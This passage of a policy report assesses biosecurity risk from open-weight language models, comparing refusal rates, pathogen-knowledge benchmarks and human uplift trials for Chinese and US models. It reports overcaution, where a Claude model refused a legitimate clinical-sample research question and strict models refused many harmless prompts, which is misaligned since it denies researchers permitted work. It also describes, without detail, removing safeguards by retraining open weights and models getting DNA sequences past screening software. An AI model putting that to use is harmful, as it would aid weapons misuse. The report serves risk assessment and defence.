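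Refusals had little effect on these scores. On Meta's two private tests on handling and producing biological agents, gpt-oss refused 3% to 4% of the questions. One of these was the only test on which Qwen3-Coder came first, with 51.0% against 50.3% for gpt-oss. If Meta scored refusals as wrong answers, gpt-oss was right on about 52% of the questions it answered, which is higher than Qwen3-Coder's score. The margins of error are almost 5 points, so both differences are too small to rank the two models reliably.

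How often gpt-oss refuses depends heavily on the type of question, so Meta's refusal counts don't establish that it is hardly stricter than the other three models. It refused 0.6% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, about half of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and nearly everything in Gryphon Free Response. It rarely refuses questions that resemble a science exam but almost always refuses questions about creating a biological threat. Qwen3-Coder's lack of refusals on WMDP therefore doesn't show whether it would refuse a plainly dangerous request.

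If a study measures knowledge with one set of questions and refusal with another, it can't show how accurately a model would answer the questions it refuses. Reflection's comparison can show that Beam knows about as much virology as DeepSeek V4 Pro and refuses more dangerous questions, but not that the two would answer those dangerous questions equally accurately. OpenAI's design comes closer to testing this, because Gryphon Free Response scores the accuracy of answers to the questions that the released model refused. No one has published the same test for the current Chinese models and Beam with all refusals removed, though that would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

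### Results from Shanghai AI Laboratory

Chinese researchers have also tested both knowledge and refusal on Chinese and Western models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It sorts models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and a red zone in which development or deployment should stop. The paper's biology and chemistry tests cover hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse inappropriate requests for it. The biology tests also cover the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols.

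The laboratory tested 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten included open models from Meta and Mistral and closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen. "Most" of 18 means at least ten, so the concern must include some non-Chinese models. The laboratory rates hazardous biological knowledge as a higher risk than protocol troubleshooting, but the yellow zone covers both knowledge and refusal, so it is impossible to tell from the zone alone which of the two put a model there.

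In the same study, Shanghai AI Lab also tested the models' general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, R1-0528 scored 83.6% and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning switched off, scored 82.9%. But on Anthropic's pathogen evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than three times as high as R1-0528. If both sets of results are right, R1-0528 did far worse on pathogens than its general knowledge would suggest, which is the opposite of what the capability hypothesis predicts. R1-0528's refusals or the kind of task Anthropic set could explain part of the difference. Leading models also score so close together on MMLU-Pro that the test may miss real differences between them.

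These results are now old. The laboratory's next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added newer models such as GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, but it updated its tests for five other risks and left out biology and chemistry.

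## Trials with human participants

The tests described so far score a model's answers. But a person using a model also has to know what to ask, notice when the model is wrong and act on its advice. Uplift trials measure how well people do this by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Only one published trial appears to have tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and every participant used AI, so there was no group without it for comparison. The better evidence comes from trials of US models.

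### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about, usually novices, and assign them to groups at random. One group can use the model and the internet, while a control group has only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated or better-informed ones might choose the model. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a large gap in scores probably comes from the model.

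It is hard to keep AI away from a control group. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now include AI-generated answers, and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours, especially if they earn a bonus for doing well.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. If it is too easy, the control group does well, so the model has little room to help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot with eight people in which everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. The volunteers in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also mostly completed their task without AI. If the task is too hard, almost everyone fails, and even a helpful model may make no visible difference.

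In a planning exercise, participants write out how they would carry out a harmful task, and experts grade the plan. Researchers can use a dangerous scenario because nobody makes anything, but a plan that experts grade highly may fail in practice. In a laboratory trial, participants do the work with harmless substitutes. This tests their manual skill, but it takes far longer and usually doesn't test whether they can obtain the materials and equipment.

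### The trial of Kimi K3 and Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a planning exercise that Reflection ran before releasing Beam, to test whether Beam would give a novice more help than Kimi K3 already did. An outside company recruited people with no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, under aliases that hid which model was which. They had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, with only the model to help them.

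One expert graded the plans using a marking scheme that the consultancy Nemesys Insights wrote with two outside specialists. The scheme listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain, each marked pass or fail. The weighted passes made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of steps. The scheme left out several key items because a complete version could have been hazardous.

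The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Both medians were zero, because eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored nothing. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

These figures imply that the three people who scored above zero got about 56, 10 and 4 points. Splitting the 20 scores at random into two groups of ten would put a given group ahead by at least 6.2 points about 24% of the time. The trial is therefore very weak evidence that Kimi K3 helps novices more than Beam does. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but still sees evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

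Even a reliable gap between the groups might have come from refusals. Reflection doesn't report removing either model's refusals, and Beam refused far more of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than Kimi K3 did. Some Beam users may have scored zero because Beam refused their requests. Reflection also doesn't say whether it assigned people to the models at random.

Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this, because nobody attempted the task with only a search engine. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the score of 56 shows that Kimi K3 can help some novices a great deal or reflects that participant's own ability.

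The many zeros are less reassuring than they seem. With pass-or-fail marking and a five-hour limit, a model could give people a lot of partial help without raising their scores. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional success. If one of ten Kimi users reaches a score like 56, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. That range matters because would-be attackers could be dangerous as a group even if most of them failed. But a score of 56 doesn't mean the plan would work. The plan presumably failed a good part of an already incomplete list, and nobody tested it in a laboratory.

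Reflection's comparison suits the narrower question of whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already makes possible, and the trial gives no sign that it does. But because Kimi K3 is the baseline, the trial can't measure what Kimi K3 itself adds. Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence and sets out most of these limits.

Chinese and Western developers have both published few such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one, by Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

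### Planning trials of US models

Anthropic ran the trial as part of its 2025 testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares the trial's design with those of the Kimi K3 trial and two larger studies of US models.

| Models | Participants | Control group | Task | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and Beam | 20 | None | Written plan, 5 hours | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8–10 per group | Internet only | Written plan, up to 2 days | Removed |
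| Various, mainly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 57 | Internet only | Biology tasks on a computer, up to 13 hours | On |
| Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 153 | Internet only | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | Filters off |

Anthropic asked participants to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.53 times the control group's score. Every participant made at least one critical error, but the Claude groups made substantially fewer than the control group.

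These figures are uncertain because each group had only 8 to 10 people. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If that margin describes how much individuals varied, the 38-point gap between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is much weaker if the margin is the standard error of each group's average, because the gap is then only about twice its own standard error.

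Ratios like 2.53 depend heavily on the score in the denominator. Kimi users scored more than 16 times as high as Beam users on average, but only because the Beam average was close to zero. Anthropic's ratio is more informative because its control group scored well above zero.

A larger planning study did not confirm any uplift for biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which tested a pre-release model for Amazon in collaboration with Nemesys Insights. Participants had a little relevant education, such as one college microbiology course for the biological scenarios. Some planned with the model from the start, some never had it, and others planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much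 the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one.

The experts who graded the plans didn't know which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality. Their result and Anthropic's don't necessarily conflict, since the models, participants and grading all differed. But Anthropic's 2.53 may not apply to every strong model, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 may not give people the same advantage.

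### Novices working at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study of novices answering biology questions and doing longer computational tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them.

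On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, compared with 31% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but not on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). These comparisons may understate what experts can do, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The question-and-answer results also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, did the longer tasks.

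The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the MBCT, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these tests, novices may therefore mostly have passed on the models' answers, and sometimes made them worse.

Models made no clear difference on only one task, a long virology exercise in which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Much of the benefit of using a model may normally come from finding the right source, so people who already have it would gain less.

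Although the models' safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, because the figure comes from what participants happened to write, and many of the tasks looked like ordinary science. Models that refuse openly dangerous requests often answer laboratory questions, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did. Participants could also switch to another model when one refused. For tasks like these, a Chinese model's low refusal rate would have given a novice little extra help.

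### Novices in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written procedure. The developers' safety filters were off.

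The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that gap could also be due to chance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

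So few participants completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the model. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the actual, low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a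 moderate one.

Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both the group with access to models and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Those with access thought less of the models as the weeks went by, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Is hands-on skill the main obstacle?

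Some people took the low completion rates as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Hong and colleagues lean partly this way, suggesting that demonstrations may convey things like sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than a written conversation does. On this view, a model could score far above virologists on written tests and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab.

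The same trial contains evidence against this view. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it relies on practised technique, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. A later analysis suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures on another task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied set and join them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 of the people with models had requested the right fragments but only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual work look like the bottleneck. But many had also requested wrong fragments and used them. Only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate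 at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may be too high for novices in general. Participants who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful or more able, in which case better advice would not give everyone else the same chance. But choosing the fragments is a computational problem, so stronger models could remove that obstacle without anyone getting better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

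In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) of the research organisation RAND argue that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they list what such a project needs, and argue that a language model can put those things into words.

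They then asked three models from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

Their argument is better evidence about the models' advice than about what a novice could do with it. One successful bomb-maker doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemical synthesis may be a poor guide to work with living cells. No novice followed the models' instructions in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, which used newer models, most participants failed. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer or start with more training.

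SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak take a position between the two in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to causing harm need only basic laboratory skills.

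Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students who enter an annual biological engineering competition, as evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills. But most of those people had teachers and colleagues to correct them, and Active Site's participants did not. The participants' results support only part of the argument, because many learned one basic technique on their own but few completed the whole series of tasks.

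### How far the results apply to Chinese models

The results from Scale AI and SecureBio probably carry over best, because novices in that study benefited largely by relaying the models' answers. Kimi K3 scored 60% on the HPCT in Reflection's tests, while the study's models averaged 41.1% on their own. On the MBCT, Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, compared with 49.2% for the study's best model. The versions of the tests may differ, but a novice using Kimi K3 would probably do at least as well on such questions as the study's participants did.

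Anthropic's trial is harder to apply to Chinese models. Participants who used Sonnet 3.7, an older model, scored 1.53 times as high as the control group. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored less than half as high as Sonnet 3.7 on Anthropic's pathogen evaluations, so it would probably have helped participants less. The best Chinese models of 2026 are much stronger, and one could plausibly match Opus 4's result, but nobody has published the same trial with any of them.

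Members of the public also can't get the version of Claude that Anthropic's participants used, which had its safeguards removed, but a skilled user can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. If a Chinese open model gave participants the same advantage in such a trial, the result would apply to a model that people outside the company could use. The same would be true of an equally capable open model from the United States.

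For laboratory work, DeepSeek V4 Pro is a reasonable match for the models that Active Site tested. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5, which participants could use in the last two weeks of the trial. A repeat with V4 Pro might therefore also find at most a modest benefit. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with the later GPT-5.2, so it might do better if it avoids the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

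Other differences could reduce the benefit. Active Site's participants could compare answers from three companies' models, and 60% of those given access to models uploaded images. Someone relying on a single model that can't read images, such as R1, could do neither. Anthropic's participants also had Claude's research tools, which don't come with downloaded weights.

Researchers could give Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 the questions that Active Site's participants asked and check whether the advice is correct, without running another eight-week trial. This would show whether the Chinese models still make the mistakes that held people back in 2025, but not how well novices follow the advice.

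## What each kind of result implies for risk

Compliance tests are a good guide to what an attacker could get from a model as its developer released it, but anyone who holds the model's weights can change it. CAISI notes in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A BioTIER score may therefore describe a version of the model that a serious attacker wouldn't use.

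### Refusals that users can remove

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.ai concedes this about open models in general. An attacker doesn't need the skill to remove refusals, because a capable team can do it once and publish the altered model for everyone else. People have already altered many open models to disable their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review.

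On this view, capability alone determines how risky an open model is. Beam refuses about twice as many of BioTIER's hazardous prompts as GLM-5.2, but the two models score almost the same on the HPCT, the test of pathogen knowledge. If someone removed the refusals from both models, they would probably be about equally useful to an attacker.

The usual reply is that most people never alter a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and that hosting sites can deter many casual malicious users by removing a model. It describes highly motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere, as a greater concern. According to the framework, misuse through alteration of the largest models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models are so demanding to run and retrain. Most other people use a hosted copy, where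 the host's safeguards can still apply.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up when an open model refuses. That number depends largely on how many would-be attackers can get an altered copy. Beam's refusal rate on BioTIER is about 30 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2's, so if no attacker had an altered copy, Beam would refuse about 30 more of every 100 hazardous requests. If half of the requests went to altered copies, the difference would fall to 15, and if nine in ten did, to 3.

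The cost of running a large model may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher spent $4.59 in total to ask Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and several other models a question through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many models. An individual therefore doesn't need a data centre to use Kimi K3. But the question was legitimate, so this doesn't show that models on such services would answer a dangerous one.

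Refusals also tend to stop the less dangerous people. Experts who tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 thought the real threat came from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. Someone who gives up after a refusal would probably also have given up in the laboratory. Refusals are still worth adding to an open model because they take little effort, but they can't make a dangerous model safe to release.

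### Four combinations of capability and refusals

A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone. In the table below, "high" capability means a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a weapon.

| Capability | Refusals | On a hosted service | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Little risk, because the answers don't help much | Little risk, unless retraining or new tools make the model more capable |
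| Low | Many | Little risk, but some researchers lose useful answers | The same as with few refusals, once someone removes them |
| High | Few | Serious risk until the host adds safeguards or withdraws the model | Serious risk that the developer can't reverse |
| High | Many | Risk depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks | Casual users get little help, but anyone with an altered copy gets all of it |

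Refusals reduce risk most when a capable model runs on a hosted service. A compliance test of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service would therefore be better evidence of how well those companies control risk than CAISI's tests, which covered only the downloaded weights.

DeepSeek's R1 belongs in the first row if Anthropic was right that it answered most weapons questions but posed no materially new risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss belongs in the second, because OpenAI reported that even versions it had retrained for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 refuse few requests, and they belong in either the first row or the third, depending on what they can do.

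The table uses a single threshold, but according to the framework, the threshold should be lower for open models than for hosted ones, partly because an open release reaches skilled and unskilled attackers at the same time. In the framework, the threshold also depends on society's defences, so a model might be too dangerous to release today but acceptable once DNA suppliers check their orders more carefully.

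### Have open models passed the threshold?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said it could not rule out the need because Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

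Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run software for a user. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as one where a model can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

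All the models OpenAI tested beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates on questions of tacit knowledge, but did worse than the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Seven experts who tried a version without refusals rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. In August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High", again as a precaution.

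CAISI later judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable overall as GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2. So people can now download models with about the same general ability as one that OpenAI had put safeguards on because it might be dangerous. If their ability in weapons-relevant biology has risen along with their general ability, the claim that Chinese models "only refuse less" is much less reassuring than it was for R1.

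This is an inference from general capability, because CAISI didn't test knowledge of biological weapons. The biology benchmarks only partly support it. Kimi K3 came close to GPT-5.5 on several of them, while GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.2 on World-Class Biology. Even if the inference is right, it doesn't establish that the open models are dangerous. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out the danger, and the same doubt would apply to a model that matches GPT-5. Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models of about this level, found at most a modest benefit for novices, though it could easily have missed one.

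Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, predicted this situation in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025), a week after Opus 4 came out. He argued that R1 had posed little specific risk because it reproduced only general reasoning skills. He worried about a later open model that was as capable as Opus 4 and still had few guardrails. He expected other developers to catch up within months, because Anthropic had no secret technique. By CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek took about eight months to match GPT-5, so Adler was roughly right about the pace, at least for general ability.

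Adler conceded that Anthropic might be wrong about Opus 4, that few people want to hurt others with biological weapons, and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than expected, but did not think it safe to rely on any of this. Adler chose DeepSeek as an example for three reasons. Two of them, that anyone can download the model and that nobody can enforce safeguards on it, apply to any open model. Only the third, that DeepSeek is outside US jurisdiction, concerns China, and Adler noted that China has the same problem with US models.

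How much these results matter depends on whether developers must rule out danger or critics must show evidence of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model is dangerous, and they can easily remove them later. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so the same caution would often mean not publishing. Someone who wants evidence of harm before restricting a model could reasonably say that the case against Kimi K3 is unproven. Both standards apply equally to US open models such as Beam.

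More testing would reduce the doubt. Anthropic ran its pathogen evaluations on R1 and published the scores, but nobody appears to have published results from the same tests for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Until someone does, we can't assume that Anthropic's reassuring judgement about R1 also applies to them.

### Evidence of actual misuse

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper about advanced open-weight models, reported in February that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of them. It warned against taking this as evidence of safety, partly because small changes to a model can cause failures that standard tests miss.

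Misuse of a downloaded model is also hard to detect, because a private copy by default sends no usage records to the developer. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in policy, makes an exception for open models hosted in the cloud, since the host may keep records. Otherwise, the framework offers developers only indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models or altered copies shared publicly. Someone could plan an attack for months with a private copy of Kimi K3, and the first sign might be a suspicious order for materials.

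Serious attempts to make a biological weapon are probably also so rare that we can learn little from a year without a success. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten groups try each year and that open models double each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The chance of a year without a success would fall only from 90% to 82%. Someone who had given the doubling a 50% chance would still give it a 47% chance after such a year. A year without a success is much better evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised each group's chance to 30%, such a year would happen only about 3% of the time. Even this assumes that ten groups are trying, and nobody knows how many are.

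The altered copies that people share are better documented, but they are weak evidence about biological weapons because people probably remove refusals for many reasons, including irritation at models that decline harmless questions.

### Does one more open model matter?

Even if open models have passed the threshold, a developer can argue that its own release changes little because attackers already have equally capable models. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight than before to how much the model would add to the harm already possible with existing technology, because the company could do little about misuse after the release.

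Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns.

OpenAI had applied that reasoning to its own hosted models just before it released gpt-oss. Its report on ChatGPT Agent says that recent capability gains may each look minor but could together take a model over the "High" threshold. Releasing gpt-oss was consistent with this reasoning because OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with that threshold. A fixed threshold can stop a gradual rise in capability that comparisons with other models would allow.

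The framework is partly vulnerable to the same problem. It recommends lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. But as closed models improve, a model like GPT-5 falls further behind them without becoming any less able to help an attacker. A new open model of that ability could then qualify for lighter checks, even though OpenAI treated GPT-5 as possibly dangerous. The framework also keeps fixed red lines and recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. Those reviews could correct the problem if developers carry them out.

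The argument that one more model adds little also depends on whether one developer or every Chinese developer withholds its models. If Z.ai alone had withheld GLM-5.2, an attacker could have used Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the attacker could still use Beam or Inkling 1T, which scored about as well on at least one test of virology or pathogens. On present evidence, Chinese models as a group add little hazardous knowledge to what other open models offer. They may add more in other ways, since Kimi K3 did better than its non-Chinese rivals at getting DNA sequences past screening software.

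But this comparison assumes that the non-Chinese models would have been released even without the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Reflection both used Chinese models to judge how much risk their own releases would add. Without those models, they might have been more cautious, or they might have published the weights anyway. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

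### The case for open models

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, The Next Web reports. Papadatos also argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", so a model with weak safeguards could be more dangerous than a slightly more capable one with strong safeguards. This supports improving the safeguards on hosted models, and withholding a model's weights if users could remove its safeguards.

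Defenders of open release point to a case from cybersecurity. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after US models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

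Defenders probably benefit less in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to its users almost at once, while a new vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

The stronger argument in biology is that refusals hinder ordinary research. In the comparison on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research a method for preparing clinical samples. A molecular biologist gave the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each, and gave the older Claude Opus 5 75%. This was a single question, and the biologist who wrote it also graded the answers. But the refusal is consistent with BioTIER's finding that the strictest Claude models refused more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

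The framework lists other benefits of open weights. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own computers, researchers can study how a model works internally, and people in poorer countries can adapt models to their needs. None of these uses requires a model to answer BioTIER's most dangerous prompts. Beam refused most of the hazardous prompts and still answered 97% of the harmless ones, so a developer can support open release and also want more refusals.

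### What could reduce the risk

Refusal training works best when a company also controls access to the model. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included separate programs that checked requests and replies on its service. Anthropic could also look for new jailbreaks and improve its defences. Developers of open models can publish similar filters with the weights, but anyone running a private copy can switch the filters off.

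Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. In the best-known test, the Deep Ignorance study (summarised in *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*), researchers removed material relevant to biological risk from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. They still scored far below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of the kind of material that had been removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

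However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The models were also small, with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3.

Filtering was less successful for OpenAI's gpt-oss, where it had no noticeable effect on the model's biology capabilities. The filter may have removed too little, or a larger model may be better at inferring what is missing. According to the framework, researchers don't yet know which training material produces which capabilities. Stricter filtering might also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and it can't change models that people have already downloaded.

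Developers can also withhold a model's weights or delay publishing them. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it as an online service, and later published the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after that. A delay gives software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find, but it protects less against biological attacks, which have no equally quick fix. Withholding weights permanently works only if other developers of equally capable models do the same.

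Adler calls this "the adoption problem" and proposes compulsory safety testing, perhaps with a minimum testing period so that companies don't lose out by being careful. Since no country can regulate every developer, Adler also wants the United States and China to agree on limits, as countries have done for chemical weapons. A rule that covered only one country's models would leave the other's open models available.

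Controls on DNA synthesis apply later, when someone tries to obtain biological material. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and who is asking for it. These checks work the same way whichever model the customer used and whether or not it refuses harmful requests, so they offer some protection against models people have already downloaded. They can't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence of how well such defences work against attackers who use AI. In Reflection's test, open models could already get some sequences of concern past screening software, so the software will need to improve as the models do.
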